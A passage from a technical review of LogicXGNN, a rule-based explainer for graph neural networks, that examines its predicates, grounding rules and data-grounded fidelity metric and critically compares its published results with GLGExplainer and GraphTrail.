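| $p_2$ | One | 1 |
| $p_3$ | Two | 1 |
| $p_4$ | Three | 0 |
| $p_5$ | Four | 1 |
| $p_6$ | Four | 0 |

### Thresholds from averages, applied to single nodes

Geng and colleagues call the predicates "model-faithful" because they are constructed to align with the network's predictions. The thresholds do align with the predictions when applied to whole graphs, but less closely when applied to nodes. Any graph with a mean of at least 0.18 must contain a node with a value of at least 0.18, which gives that node code 1, but a graph below the threshold can contain such a node too. G1 has a mean of 0.125, but one of its leaves has the value 0.2. A leaf in G3 and the centre of G2 also have code 1. All five graphs contain a node with code 1, so the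 code alone doesn't separate the classes here, and the rule must also use the shapes.

Even the guarantee in the other direction is limited when more than one entry is informative. Suppose a graph has two nodes with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both thresholds are 0.4. The graph embedding is (0.5, 0.5), which passes both thresholds, but no node has the code (1, 1). A decision tree also applies some thresholds only on certain branches, while the node code applies every threshold to every node.

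The argument also depends on the type of pooling. Geng and colleagues define the method for networks that average their node embeddings. With maximum pooling, the match would be exact for a single entry, because the maximum passes a threshold exactly when at least one node does. With sum pooling, the match could fail completely. Thirty atoms with a value of 0.1 each add up to 3, so the molecule would pass a threshold of 2 even though every atom is far below it.

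The predicates also record presence and discard counts, which affect the mean. For example, two graphs might each have ten nodes, with a value of 0.5 at one node in the first graph and three in the second, and 0.1 at the rest. Their means are 0.14 and 0.22, so a threshold of 0.18 separates them. But the two graphs can have the same predicates, in which case no rule over those predicates can give them different classes. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Geng and colleagues replaced presence with counts and proved that a vector of predicate counts can distinguish graphs that mean, minimum and maximum pooling cannot.

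### From predicates to class rules

LogicXGNN lists the training graphs in a table, with a 1 or 0 for each predicate. Every row is already a conjunction that describes one graph. The row for G1, for example, requires $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_4$ to be present and the other three predicates to be absent. Joining all the rows of a class with "or" would give a rule, but a long one that covers only combinations in the training data. LogicXGNN therefore trains another decision tree, which predicts the class from the predicates. For the five graphs it needs one question:

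$$\neg p_3 \Rightarrow \text{class } 0, \qquad p_3 \Rightarrow \text{class } 1$$

The published rule for Mutagenicity with at most two questions per molecule is a more typical result:

$$(\neg p_2 \wedge p_{20}) \vee (p_2 \wedge \neg p_{38}) \Rightarrow \text{mutagenic}$$

$$(\neg p_2 \wedge \neg p_{20}) \vee (p_2 \wedge p_{38}) \Rightarrow \text{not mutagenic}$$

The decision tree tests $p_2$ first, then $p_{20}$ if $p_2$ is absent or $p_{38}$ if it is present. Each path from the root to a leaf is a conjunction, and "or" joins the paths that end in the same class, so the rule for each class is automatically in disjunctive normal form.

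Each graph follows exactly one path through the decision tree, so exactly one class rule is true of it. This removes a problem that Geng and colleagues found in GLGExplainer, where both class rules could hold at once. But the tree also assigns a class when it has no relevant evidence. If a new molecule contained only neighbourhood shapes that never occurred in training, all its predicates would be false, and the rule above would classify it as not mutagenic. An explainer that returned no class would at least show the user that the rule did not apply.

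The published rules don't always preserve the guarantee. In the appendix, one clause for IMDB requires $p_{267}$ to be both true and false, and another does the same with $p_{268}$. As printed, a graph that has $p_{267}$ but lacks both $p_0$ and $p_{274}$ satisfies neither class rule. A decision tree could not have produced these clauses, so they are probably typing errors.

A more important limitation is that the table includes only training graphs that the network classifies correctly, so the rule learner receives no examples of the network's mistakes. On Mutagenicity, the default network had a test accuracy of 79%. If its training accuracy was similar, the table left out about a fifth of the molecules.

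This makes the rules less useful for finding faults in a network. GLGExplainer's formula misclassified all the BAMultiShapes graphs with three shapes, which led Azzolin and colleagues to discover that their network did too. LogicXGNN would have dropped those graphs before learning its rules, so its rules could reproduce the error only by generalising from other graphs.

### Orbits and grounding rules

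To describe a predicate in terms of node features, LogicXGNN has to compare neighbourhoods of the same shape position by position. This requires a consistent order for the positions, but some of them are interchangeable. If a centre node has three leaves, for example, swapping two of them does not change the shape, so there is no principled way to order the leaves.

A relabelling of the nodes that preserves all the edges is an *automorphism*. The *orbit* of a node is the set of nodes that automorphisms can put in its place:

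$$\mathrm{Orb}(v) = \{u : \pi(v) = u \text{ for some automorphism } \pi\}$$

The centre with three leaves has two orbits, one containing the centre and the other containing the three leaves. LogicXGNN puts the central node's orbit first and sorts the others by size. It breaks ties by the nodes' degrees, then by their distances from the central node, and finally by their IDs in the data.

It then joins the features of all the orbits, in this order, into one vector $Z$. An orbit with one node contributes that node's features. For a larger orbit, $Z$ contains the frequency of each value if the features are discrete and the mean if they are continuous. In G1, node 1 is a leaf of type A attached to a centre with degree 3 and type B, so its vector is (1, A, 3, B). The two ends of a single edge would normally form one orbit, but here the central node is an orbit of its own, so the two nodes' features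 stay separate.

Predicates with the same hash differ only in their codes, so LogicXGNN trains a decision tree to tell them apart using $Z$. In the five graphs, for example, the leaves of type A all have code 0 and those of type B all have code 1. The resulting *grounding rules* define $p_1$ as "one neighbour, type A" and $p_2$ as "one neighbour, type B". A chemist can apply rules of this form to a molecule without running the network.

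The predicate $p_3$ is the only one with its hash, so its shape alone is enough to identify it. Geng and colleagues describe the shape as a node with two edges, and obtain the final explanation:

$$\forall v\ \big(\mathrm{degree}(v) \ne 2\big) \Rightarrow \text{class } 0, \qquad \exists v\ \big(\mathrm{degree}(v) = 2\big) \Rightarrow \text{class } 1$$

This is correct for all five graphs, but it doesn't quite follow from the method's definitions. In G4 and G5, both degree-2 nodes are corners of triangles. A neighbourhood includes the edges between a node's neighbours, so the shape behind $p_3$ should be a triangle. The middle node in a chain of three nodes has degree 2 but is not in a triangle, so the degree rule puts the chain in class 1, while a strict reading of $p_3$ puts it in class 0.

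The example seems to ignore edges between neighbours throughout. It assigns the same hash to the centres of G2 and G5, although two of the four neighbours are joined in G5 and none are in G2, so the definition treats the shapes as different. Ignoring these edges is closer to what the network does, since a one-layer network receives no information about edges between a node's neighbours except through the neighbours' features.

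### Where grounding rules lose information

A grounding rule approximates the embedding code, and sometimes $Z$ does not contain enough information to recover the code exactly. In a chain of seven atoms seen from its middle, for example, the two arms are symmetrical, so each orbit other than the centre contains one atom from each arm. Suppose the arms, read outwards, are N–C–O and C–C–C in one molecule, and N–C–C and C–C–O in another. If the centres match, the two $Z$ vectors are identical, because both molecules have one nitrogen and one carbon next to the centre, two carbons in the next positions, and one oxygen and one carbon at the ends. A three-layer network can distinguish them, because the nitrogen and oxygen are on the same arm in only one of the molecules. If the two middle atoms have different codes, every grounding rule based on $Z$ must be wrong about one of them.

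The order of the orbits can also cause errors. Geng and colleagues write that it is the same for all isomorphic subgraphs, but their proof shows only that it is fixed for a given graph with a given numbering. For example, if we ignore hydrogens, 3-methylhexane has a carbon with arms of one, two and three carbons. The first atoms of the two longer arms are not interchangeable, but each is an orbit of one node, with degree 2, one step from the centre. Only their identifying numbers break the tie, and these are arbitrary. A condition on one arm could therefore apply to the other arm in a differently numbered molecule of the same shape.

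The paper describes two ways to decide whether a new graph has a predicate. The main text refers to the original definition, which requires the node's embedding and therefore the network. An appendix counts the predicate as present if the graph contains a matching subgraph, or if a neighbourhood has the right shape and satisfies the grounding rule. The two tests can give different results when the grounding rule is wrong about a code. Only the appendix's test measures what a user could do with the explanation alone.

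### One predicate from the BBBP dataset

The paper explains how to read one real grounding rule, for a predicate called $p_{36}$ on the BBBP dataset. It uses orbits of edges as well as nodes, so it can include conditions on pairs of bonded atoms. Orbit 0 is the central atom, orbit 2 is another position in the neighbourhood, and orbit 3 is a set of four interchangeable edges. Let $o$ be the number of oxygen atoms in orbit 2. Let $a$ be the number of edges in orbit 3 that join carbon to oxygen, and $b$ the number that join carbon to nitrogen. A neighbourhood with the right shape satisfies the rule if

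$$(o = 1 \wedge a \ge 1) \vee (o = 0 \wedge a \ge 2 \wedge b = 0)$$

Under the first clause, an oxygen in orbit 2 and one carbon–oxygen bond among the four edges are sufficient. The second clause covers neighbourhoods without that oxygen, which need at least two carbon–oxygen bonds among the four edges and no carbon–nitrogen bonds. A neighbourhood that satisfies the first clause can therefore also contain carbon–nitrogen bonds.

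A single drawing could not express this rule, because it would fix every atom, while the rule allows many combinations and excludes others. LogicXGNN also displays the five most common subgraphs for the predicate, with the percentage of cases in which each occurs. A display like this would help GraphTrail's users see that a concept has several forms.

The grounding rule is still incomplete as an explanation, because it describes when $p_{36}$ is present but not how $p_{36}$ affects the prediction. The predicate does not appear in either of the BBBP class rules the paper prints. A chemist can't conclude from the grounding rule that oxygen helps or hinders a molecule's passage into the brain.

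Grounding rules can also handle continuous features, which GraphTrail's computation trees cannot. To demonstrate this, Geng and colleagues replaced the atom types in part of the Mutagenicity dataset with random numbers. One clause of the resulting rule required feature 0 to exceed 0.94 in orbit 0, feature 1 to exceed 0.04 in orbit 3, and feature 4 to be at most 0.14 in orbit 2. The experiment shows that the format works, but the thresholds have no chemical meaning because the features were random. A test on real measurements would be more informative.

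### Recovering the BAMultiShapes rule

Geng and colleagues tested whether LogicXGNN could find a known rule in BAMultiShapes, a dataset with planted house ($H$), wheel ($W$) and grid ($G$) shapes. They report that with a decision tree of depth 5 (at most five tests per graph), $p_{52} \wedge p_{55}$ corresponded to $H \wedge W$, and $p_{280} \wedge p_{113}$ to $W \wedge G$. They also report that the method recovered the complete rule at depth 10.

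The full depth-5 rules in the appendix support only part of this. The pair $p_{52} \wedge p_{55}$ appears in a clause for class 1 that also requires three other predicates ($p_8$, $p_{280}$ and $p_{324}$) to be absent. The same clause with $\neg p_{55}$ leads to class 0, so the rule requires both predicates, as it should if they stand for a house and a wheel. For the other pair, two clauses for class 1 require $p_{280}$ and exclude the same three predicates ($p_{204}$, $p_{698}$ and $p_{1817}$). They differ only in that one requires $p_{113}$ and the other excludes it, so they reduce to a single clause without $p_{113}$. Decision trees often contain such splits, because a split can make one branch purer without changing the majority class in either. The subgraphs for $p_{280}$ and $p_{113}$ may well show a wheel and a grid, but the rule does not use the combination.

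The paper identifies no clause for a house and a grid at depth 5 and doesn't print the depth-10 rule, so readers can't check whether the recovery is complete. It also says, citing the GraphTrail paper, that GLGExplainer and GraphTrail failed to extract comparable rules. That claim overlooks the formula in the original GLGExplainer paper, although the researchers had to rewrite one of the formula's concepts by hand.

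Even a complete recovery would be weak evidence about the network. The network's test accuracy on this dataset was 80.5%, but the rule learner received only correctly classified graphs, so it was in effect learning the true labels. A good result would show that the predicates can represent houses, wheels and grids, without showing that the network combines them in the same way.

The method divides the data finely. Its predicates are numbered up to at least $p_{4495}$ for a training set of about 32,000 nodes, which is roughly seven nodes per predicate. This may be partly because the shapes are small and attached to random graphs. No two nodes of a house are more than two steps apart, so in a three-layer network every house node's neighbourhood includes some of the random graph. The same house can therefore have many different hashes.

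### Shapes that the network cannot distinguish

The hash can separate nodes to which a standard network must give the same embedding, although Geng and colleagues state in a footnote that leaving features out of the hash gives their structural patterns the same expressiveness as such a network. In a two-layer network, for example, the carbons of a triangle and those of a six-carbon ring get the same embedding. Their neighbourhoods have different shapes and therefore different hashes, so LogicXGNN would create two predicates for them.

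This improves the drawings. GraphTrail may illustrate a triangle with a six-carbon ring, while LogicXGNN distinguishes the two. But if six-carbon rings happen to be common in one class, LogicXGNN's rule may include them and not triangles. A user would conclude that the ring matters, although the network may respond to a triangle in the same way.

The team's later paper, *Beyond Message Passing*, treats the extra detail as an advantage. It uses almost the same kind of predicate, pairing a hash of the neighbourhood with a state that a decision tree learns from the features. Geng and colleagues prove that such predicates can distinguish neighbourhoods that 1-WL and standard networks cannot. This makes their system, which replaces the neural network, a more powerful classifier. In an explainer, it also means that the rule can describe differences in the data that have no effect on the network.

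The paper's reason for including the hash raises a similar doubt. LogicXGNN takes structural information directly from the graph because it often becomes hard to recover from the embeddings after several layers, as the embeddings of different nodes grow similar (an effect known as *oversmoothing*). The hash is a sensible shortcut if that information is still present but hard to extract, but if the network has lost it, a rule that depends on it can't accurately describe how the network decides.

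The hash can also be too coarse. The colour test cannot tell decalin and bicyclopentyl apart. In decalin, the whole carbon skeleton lies within three steps of either carbon shared by the two rings, and in bicyclopentyl, within three steps of either carbon that joins them. A three-layer network therefore gives these carbons the same hash, although only decalin contains a six-carbon ring. The network can't distinguish these carbons either, so the predicate is faithful in this case, but one drawing would not represent both molecules.

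Much of a neighbourhood may also be irrelevant to the prediction. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, argue that LogicXGNN's subgraphs may contain redundant structure specific to individual nodes, which makes the rules less general. For example, in a three-layer network, an extra atom three bonds from a nitro group's nitrogen changes the hash of the nitrogen's neighbourhood, even if the network hardly responds to that atom. GraphTrail splits patterns in the same way and also separates them by atom type. LogicXGNN handles atom types better, because neighbourhoods with different atoms share a predicate if their shapes and codes match.

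Cavalcante and Rocha build their own rules from *abductive explanations*, which are minimal sets of input features that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Suppose three words in a document contribute +5, +2 and −3 to the lead of the predicted class over its only rival. If the +5 word stays, the lead is at least 2, even if the +2 word is removed and the −3 word remains, so the +5 word is sufficient by itself. LogicXGNN's predicates don't guarantee the prediction in this way.

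The check is easy here because the researchers study a simplified network whose scores are sums of separate feature contributions. It would be much harder for the nonlinear networks that LogicXGNN normally explains. The researchers' critique also concerns classifying single nodes, which Geng and colleagues describe briefly but did not test.

For that task, LogicXGNN joins all the predicates associated with a class using "or", without a decision tree over whole graphs. It can learn its thresholds directly from node embeddings, which removes the mismatch between averages and single nodes. However, it also loses the guarantee against conflicting rules. If two nodes have the same hash and code but the network puts them in different classes, their shared predicate could appear in both class rules.

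## Data-grounded fidelity: definition and measured gap

Geng and colleagues introduced *data-grounded fidelity* ($\mathrm{Fid}_D$), a version of subgraph fidelity, to compare LogicXGNN with GLGExplainer and GraphTrail on the explanations users see. LogicXGNN scored highest on all five standard datasets, with an average lead of 21 points over GraphTrail. GraphTrail loses almost the same amount when drawings replace its computation trees. The paper doesn't report the equivalent loss for LogicXGNN.

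### The formula

In a task with two classes, each class has a rule, and each rule is true or false of a given graph. The explainer's output is therefore a pair such as (1, 0), which means that the rule for class 0 is true and the rule for class 1 is false. The explainer predicts a class $\hat y(G)$ only when exactly one rule is true. If $y(G)$ is the class that the network predicts and $D$ is the test set, then

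$$\mathrm{Fid}_D = \frac{\sum_{G \in D} w_{y(G)}\, I\big(\hat y(G) = y(G)\big)}{\sum_{G \in D} w_{y(G)}}$$

The indicator $I$ is 1 when the explainer and the network predict the same class, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_c$ sets how much each graph of class $c$ counts. The numerator adds up the weights of the graphs on which the explainer and the network agree, and the denominator adds up all the weights. Outputs of (0, 0), where no rule applies, and (1, 1), where the rules conflict, add nothing to the numerator.

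Data-grounded fidelity measures agreement with the network's predictions, not with the true labels. In an earlier version of the paper, Geng and colleagues scored explainers on the true labels and presented it as a strength that LogicXGNN could be more accurate than the network it explained. On BAMultiShapes, its rules were 91% accurate and the network was 81% accurate. The rules must therefore have disagreed with the network on at least 10% of the graphs, so their fidelity could not have been above 90%. Geng and colleagues revised the paper twice during 2025, and by the December revision data-grounded fidelity was the main measure.

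### Four graphs scored by hand

Suppose a test set has four graphs, and the network puts three in class 0 and one in class 1. A common choice is to weight each graph by one divided by the size of its class, so each graph in class 0 has weight 1/3 and the graph in class 1 has weight 1.

| Graph | Network's class | Output of the two rules | Result | Weight | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (1, 0) | Correct | 1/3 | 1/3 |
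| B | 1 | (0, 1) | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | (0, 0) | Silent | 1/3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | (1, 1) | Conflicting | 1/3 | 0 |

The credits add up to 4/3 and the weights to 2, so $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ is 67%. With equal weights it would be 50%, because the explainer is right about two of the four graphs. Graph D gets no credit, although the rule for class 0 is true of it, because the rule for class 1 is also true of it. Graph A would have gotten no credit if its output had been (0, 1), the same as the silent and conflicting cases.

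### What the class weights do

The paper requires only that the weights be positive, and gives their purpose as protecting classes with few graphs. If the weights are one divided by the class size, as in the example, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} r_c$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $r_c$ is the share of the network's class-$c$ graphs that the explainer gets right. Statisticians call this balanced accuracy.

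Balancing fixes the problem in the earlier example of 100 graphs, where a subgraph found in every graph scored higher than a real but incomplete one.

| What decides that the concept is present | Right in class 1 | Right in class 0 | Equal weights | Balanced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 57 of 60 | 37 of 40 | 94% | 94% |
| A real subgraph, but a poor example | 20 of 60 | 38 of 40 | 58% | 64% |
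| An impossible subgraph | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 40% | 50% |
| A subgraph that every graph contains | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 50% |

With balanced weights, both useless subgraphs score exactly 50%, and the poor example scores above them. Any rule that always gives the same answer gets 50% in a two-class task, however unequal the classes are.

This baseline applies only if the explainer always gives an answer. Suppose an explainer has a separate rule for each of two classes, and each rule requires a subgraph that doesn't exist. Neither rule is true of any graph, so the explainer scores zero. An equally useless explainer with one rule and the instruction "otherwise class 0" scores 50%. Two independent rules that are each true at random half the time would score 25%, because only one of the four combinations of true and false is correct for a given graph.

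### The measured gap

Geng and colleagues trained GCNs on five datasets and averaged the results over three random seeds. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concept space | GLGExplainer, $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ | GraphTrail, concept space | GraphTrail, $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ | LogicXGNN, $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.50 | 31.09 | 84.67 | 79.82 | 82.67 |
| BBBP | 52.50 | no rules | 97.17 | 50.00 | 85.32 |
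| Mutagenicity | 62.16 | 38.98 | 73.90 | 65.93 | 81.36 |
| NCI1 | 58.09 | 9.61 | 68.70 | 60.04 | 73.81 |
| IMDB | 53.50 | 0.00 | 66.67 | 35.35 | 74.16 |

GLGExplainer loses 23 to 54 points of fidelity on the four datasets for which it found rules. It found no rules on BBBP but still has a concept-space score there, probably because that score measures the small neural network from which the formulas come. GraphTrail loses 5 to 9 points on three datasets, 31 on IMDB and 47 on BBBP. The loss on BAMultiShapes is about as large as the variation between seeds. GraphTrail's concept-space fidelity on IMDB varied by 11 points between seeds, so the size of that loss is also uncertain.

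The paper doesn't state whether the concept-space scores use class weights. If they don't, each gap reflects both the switch from concepts to drawings and the switch from equal to balanced weights. The earlier bound on the gap also requires both fidelities to use the same weights.

### Why GraphTrail scores exactly 50 on BBBP

GraphTrail scored 50.00 on BBBP with every seed. A rule would get this score under class-balanced weighting if it gave every molecule the same answer, for example because none of its drawn subgraphs occurs in any molecule. If each molecule counted equally instead, the score would be the share of the larger class, which would normally vary with the network and the test set.

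The paper's other measures support this explanation. *Precision* for a class is the share of the graphs assigned to it by the explainer that the network assigns to it too. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and $r_c$. Suppose the network puts a share $p$ of the molecules in the larger class, and the explainer always predicts that class. Averaged over the classes in proportion to their size, the two measures are

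$$\text{precision} = p^2, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

because the smaller class contributes nothing to either. The published precision is 59.12%, which gives $p$ = 76.9%. The second formula then predicts an F1 score of 66.84%, and the published value is 66.84%.

GraphTrail's explanation of BBBP therefore agrees with the network on about 77% of the molecules in the ordinary sense, although it carries no information. Its balanced score of 50% shows this, but balancing also makes the loss from 97% look much larger, at 47 points instead of 20. If the concept-space score of 97.17 is an ordinary percentage, it reflects so few errors that its balanced equivalent must lie between about 94% and 98%. The balanced gap is then at least 44 points, so it could not have arisen just because the concept-space scores were unweighted.

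Balancing also makes the score more sensitive to the smaller class. The BBBP test set has about 410 molecules, and the network puts roughly 95 of them in the smaller class. Each of these counts for about half a point of $\mathrm{Fid}_D$, three times as much as a molecule in the larger class.

### Scores below 50

GLGExplainer has a rule for each class, so its scores below 50 probably come largely from graphs that satisfy no rule or satisfy the rules for more than one class. Geng and colleagues show an example of the second problem in its rules for Mutagenicity, where the subgraph for one class is part of the subgraph for the other, so a molecule can satisfy both rules.

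Precision helps to separate these cases from wrong answers, because it covers only the graphs to which the explainer gives a class. On NCI1, GLGExplainer's precision was 68% and its $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ about 10%. Dividing $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ by precision suggests that it gave a class to only about one graph in seven. The same calculation for Mutagenicity, where precision was 71% and $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ was 39%, suggests that it gave a class to a little over half the molecules. These estimates are rough because the two measures weight the classes differently.

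Precision is less informative for BAMultiShapes, where it was 29% and $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ was 31%. GLGExplainer may have given many wrong answers, but the scores could also be low because the rule for one class was never the only true one. That class would then contribute zero to both measures, and the other class could have scores of about 60%.

GraphTrail's 35% on IMDB needs a different explanation. According to Geng and colleagues, GraphTrail produces a rule for only one class and uses the other as the default. Every graph therefore gets exactly one class, so the errors must be wrong predictions rather than missing or conflicting ones. A balanced score of 35% also means that the opposite rule would have scored 65%, so the drawings apparently carried some information but indicated the wrong class.

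Subgraph search could cause such a reversal. Suppose a concept is present when an actor's whole neighbourhood consists of six people who all appeared together, and most films with such small groups are in class 0. A search for six mutually connected actors would also match every film with a larger group. If most of those films were in class 1, the drawing would be more common in class 1 even though the concept indicated class 0. Geng and colleagues don't show GraphTrail's rule for IMDB, so this is only a possible cause.

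The three kinds of error affect users differently. A chemist can see when an explanation gives no answer or conflicting answers for a molecule, but not when its answer is wrong. $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ treats all three alike, so an explainer can raise its score by guessing. If an explainer is right about 60% of the graphs in each class and gives no answer for the rest, flipping a coin for the rest would raise its expected score from 60% to 80%. The decision tree in LogicXGNN always gives an answer and GraphTrail has a default class, but GLGExplainer has neither. If GLGExplainer scored zero on IMDB because it gave no answers, adding the rule "otherwise class 0" would have raised its score to 50% without improving the explanation. Reporting the shares of correct, wrong, missing and conflicting answers for each class would avoid this problem.

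### Where LogicXGNN's lead comes from

Geng and colleagues report in their conference abstract that $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ improves by "over 20% on average". This matches the average lead over GraphTrail, which is 21.2 percentage points. The lead ranges from 3 points on BAMultiShapes to 39 on IMDB. BBBP and IMDB account for 70% of the summed lead across datasets, and the average over the other three is 11 points.

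LogicXGNN's lead over GraphTrail has two parts. The first is the fidelity GraphTrail loses when drawings replace its trees. The second is LogicXGNN's $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ minus GraphTrail's concept-space fidelity, which is the lead that would remain if GraphTrail lost no fidelity in that replacement.

| Dataset | LogicXGNN's lead | GraphTrail's loss from its drawings | Lead without that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
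| BAMultiShapes | 2.85 | 4.85 | −2.00 |
| BBBP | 35.32 | 47.17 | −11.85 |
| Mutagenicity | 15.43 | 7.97 | 7.46 |
| NCI1 | 13.77 | 8.66 | 5.11 |
| IMDB | 38.81 | 31.32 | 7.49 |
| Average | 21.24 | 19.99 | 1.24 |

On average, GraphTrail's loss accounts for 20 of the 21 points. This supports the paper's main argument that grounding matters and that concept-space scores can hide grounding failures. It gives much less support to the claim that LogicXGNN's rules describe the networks better than GraphTrail's. LogicXGNN's rules seem to do better by 5 to 7 points on Mutagenicity, NCI1 and IMDB, but GraphTrail's trees do better on BBBP and slightly better on BAMultiShapes. The comparison slightly disadvantages LogicXGNN, because its score already includes any fidelity lost through its grounding rules.

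### Other networks and larger datasets

Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other common architectures: GraphSAGE, the graph isomorphism network (GIN) and the graph attention network (GAT). Each cell lists LogicXGNN's fidelity first and the better baseline's second.

| Dataset | GCN | GraphSAGE | GIN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 82.7 / 72.0 | 100.0 / 73.7 | 83.0 / 72.8 | 100.0 / 83.0 |
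| BBBP | 85.3 / 50.0 | 79.2 / 50.0 | 80.1 / 50.0 | 83.8 / 50.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.4 / 65.9 | 79.2 / 61.7 | 78.0 / 61.8 | 77.3 / 61.8 |
| NCI1 | 73.8 / 60.0 | 69.7 / 59.3 | 74.2 / 61.8 | 68.1 / 57.7 |
| IMDB | 74.2 / 35.4 | 76.0 / 25.7 | 75.0 / 25.7 | 72.5 / 27.0 |

LogicXGNN scores 10 to 50 points higher than GraphTrail in all 20 combinations, so the result doesn't depend on one type of network. GraphTrail scores 50.0 on BBBP in every column, which suggests that its drawings failed in the same way each time. The two scores of 100 mean little, because both networks were only 47.5% accurate on BAMultiShapes and probably gave every graph the same class.

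The researchers also ran LogicXGNN on three much larger collections of social networks. It scored 87% on 203,088 Reddit threads, 60% on 127,094 networks of Twitch users and 65% on 12,725 networks of GitHub developers. Neither baseline finished within the 12-hour limit. The Reddit result is strong, but if the weights are balanced, the Twitch score is only ten points above what a constant answer would score.

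### Figures that do not match

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The best-known example is in the paper's introduction, where Geng and colleagues illustrate the problem with GraphTrail's "66% fidelity score in its concept space" on Mutagenicity. In their results, GraphTrail's concept-space fidelity on that dataset is 73.90% and its $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ is 65.93%. The introduction therefore seems to report $\mathrm{Fid}_D$, which is measured on the subgraphs users see, as concept-space fidelity.

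The same passage states that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs for Mutagenicity matches anything in the dataset. If that were true of every run, the rule would give a constant answer and score 50%. It scored 66%, so some subgraphs did match in at least one run. The claim may be correct for the rule in the illustration, which Geng and colleagues simplified to make it easier to read.

GraphTrail's $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ on BAMultiShapes with a GCN is 79.82% in the main results, but the best baseline score in the comparison of architectures is 72.02%. LogicXGNN's lead is 3 points with the first figure and 11 with the second. For Twitch, the average of 59.71% is higher than all three individual runs that the appendix lists (57.49%, 57.81% and 55.01%).

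On BAMultiShapes and IMDB, LogicXGNN's accuracy on the true labels equals its $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ to the second decimal place, and the variation between seeds matches too. The networks were wrong on about a fifth and a quarter of the graphs respectively. In a two-class task with equal weights, accuracy and fidelity can be the same only if the rule reproduces exactly half of the network's mistakes. That is unlikely to happen on two datasets, so a copying error is more plausible. It is more likely to be in the accuracy table, because another entry there is impossible. GLGExplainer's accuracy on NCI1 appears as 3.73 ± 8.57 over three seeds, but three percentages that average 3.73 can't have a standard deviation above 6.5.

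None of these discrepancies would reverse the main result. The lead on BAMultiShapes is the most doubtful, because it is small in the main table and LogicXGNN's score on that dataset is one of the two that may be wrong.

### Is the comparison fair?

Testing GraphTrail on its subgraphs is reasonable because Armgaan and colleagues describe its output as a Boolean formula over "(sub)graph level concepts", and a user who is shown drawings of subgraphs will naturally look for those subgraphs. The problem is that LogicXGNN was tested differently.

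For the baselines, a concept counts as present only if the graph contains the one subgraph that represents it. A LogicXGNN predicate can also count as present if the graph satisfies its grounding rule, which can accept many arrangements of atoms that a search for a single subgraph would miss.

Geng and colleagues defend using grounding rules as a more complete test than matching structures alone. They have a good case, because LogicXGNN gives its users the grounding rules as part of the explanation, and $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ is supposed to test the explanation as users receive it. But this means the score reflects how much information the explanation shows as well as the quality of its concepts.

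It is unclear which test produced LogicXGNN's scores. The appendix describes checking predicates on the graph alone, while the main text refers to their original definition in terms of embeddings. If the program followed the main text, LogicXGNN's $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ would be a concept-space fidelity. The appendix is more specific, so it probably describes what the researchers did.

The missing concept-space score for LogicXGNN is a more serious problem. The results table has a dash in its place, with the explanation that the method reports only $\mathrm{Fid}_D$. Yet the score would be easy to compute, because every predicate is defined exactly in terms of the embeddings. Without it, readers cannot tell how much fidelity the grounding rules lose. On Mutagenicity, where $\mathrm{Fid}_D$ is 81%, a concept-space score of 82% would mean that the rules lose almost nothing, while 95% would mean that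 they lose more than GraphTrail's drawings do on that dataset.

In the earlier version of the paper, Geng and colleagues defined predicates by their embeddings and didn't mention evaluating rules by grounding them. Their rules for GCNs had an accuracy against the true labels of 83% on BBBP, 77% on Mutagenicity and 69% on NCI1. The accuracies in the published version are 5 to 8 points lower, although its networks are slightly more accurate. Grounding may have caused part of this drop, but the earlier method also used the true labels to choose its thresholds, which would have helped its accuracy, and the published accuracy table contains errors.

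Tuning may also have favoured LogicXGNN. Geng and colleagues report its best result across different tree depths, while the baselines used their default settings apart from the tuning that PGExplainer needed. The paper describes a split into 80% training and 20% test data, but no separate data for choosing the depth. If they chose the depth on the test set, LogicXGNN's scores are slightly too high. For example, if five depths all had a true fidelity of 80%, their scores on 200 test graphs would each vary by about 2.8 points by chance, and the best of five independent scores would be about 3 points too high on average. The real bias would be smaller, because rules of different depths make many of the same mistakes. It could still account for the whole lead on BAMultiShapes, but not for the leads on the other datasets.

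Other problems each affect only one baseline. GLGExplainer received concepts from LogicXGNN in place of expert knowledge, and it is hard to tell whether this helped or hurt. Its results also vary greatly with the local explanations, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well the method can work. For GraphTrail, the fault that puts atom types on the wrong atoms may explain much of the loss on the molecular datasets, including the failure on BBBP. Without BBBP, LogicXGNN's average lead over GraphTrail would be 18 points.

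### An experiment to separate the metric from the method

The published results for Mutagenicity fill only half of the table that a fair comparison needs.

| Rules | Concept space | One subgraph per concept | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphTrail | 73.90 | 65.93, with the faulty drawings | Not measured |
| LogicXGNN | Not measured | Not measured | 81.36, with grounding rules |

No column has a score for both methods. Filling the gaps would first require repairing GraphTrail's drawing function. A controlled experiment would then compare both methods on the same trained networks, with the same class weights and the same treatment of silent and conflicting rules, using separate validation data to choose tree depths and other settings.

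Computing the missing scores for LogicXGNN would not require new training. For the first column, the evaluator would run the network and check each predicate's original definition. For the second, they would turn off the grounding rules and keep only the most common subgraph for each predicate, which LogicXGNN already identifies. If LogicXGNN's score in the second column fell to GraphTrail's level, its current lead would come mainly from the fuller display. A lead in all three columns would instead be due to its concepts and rules.

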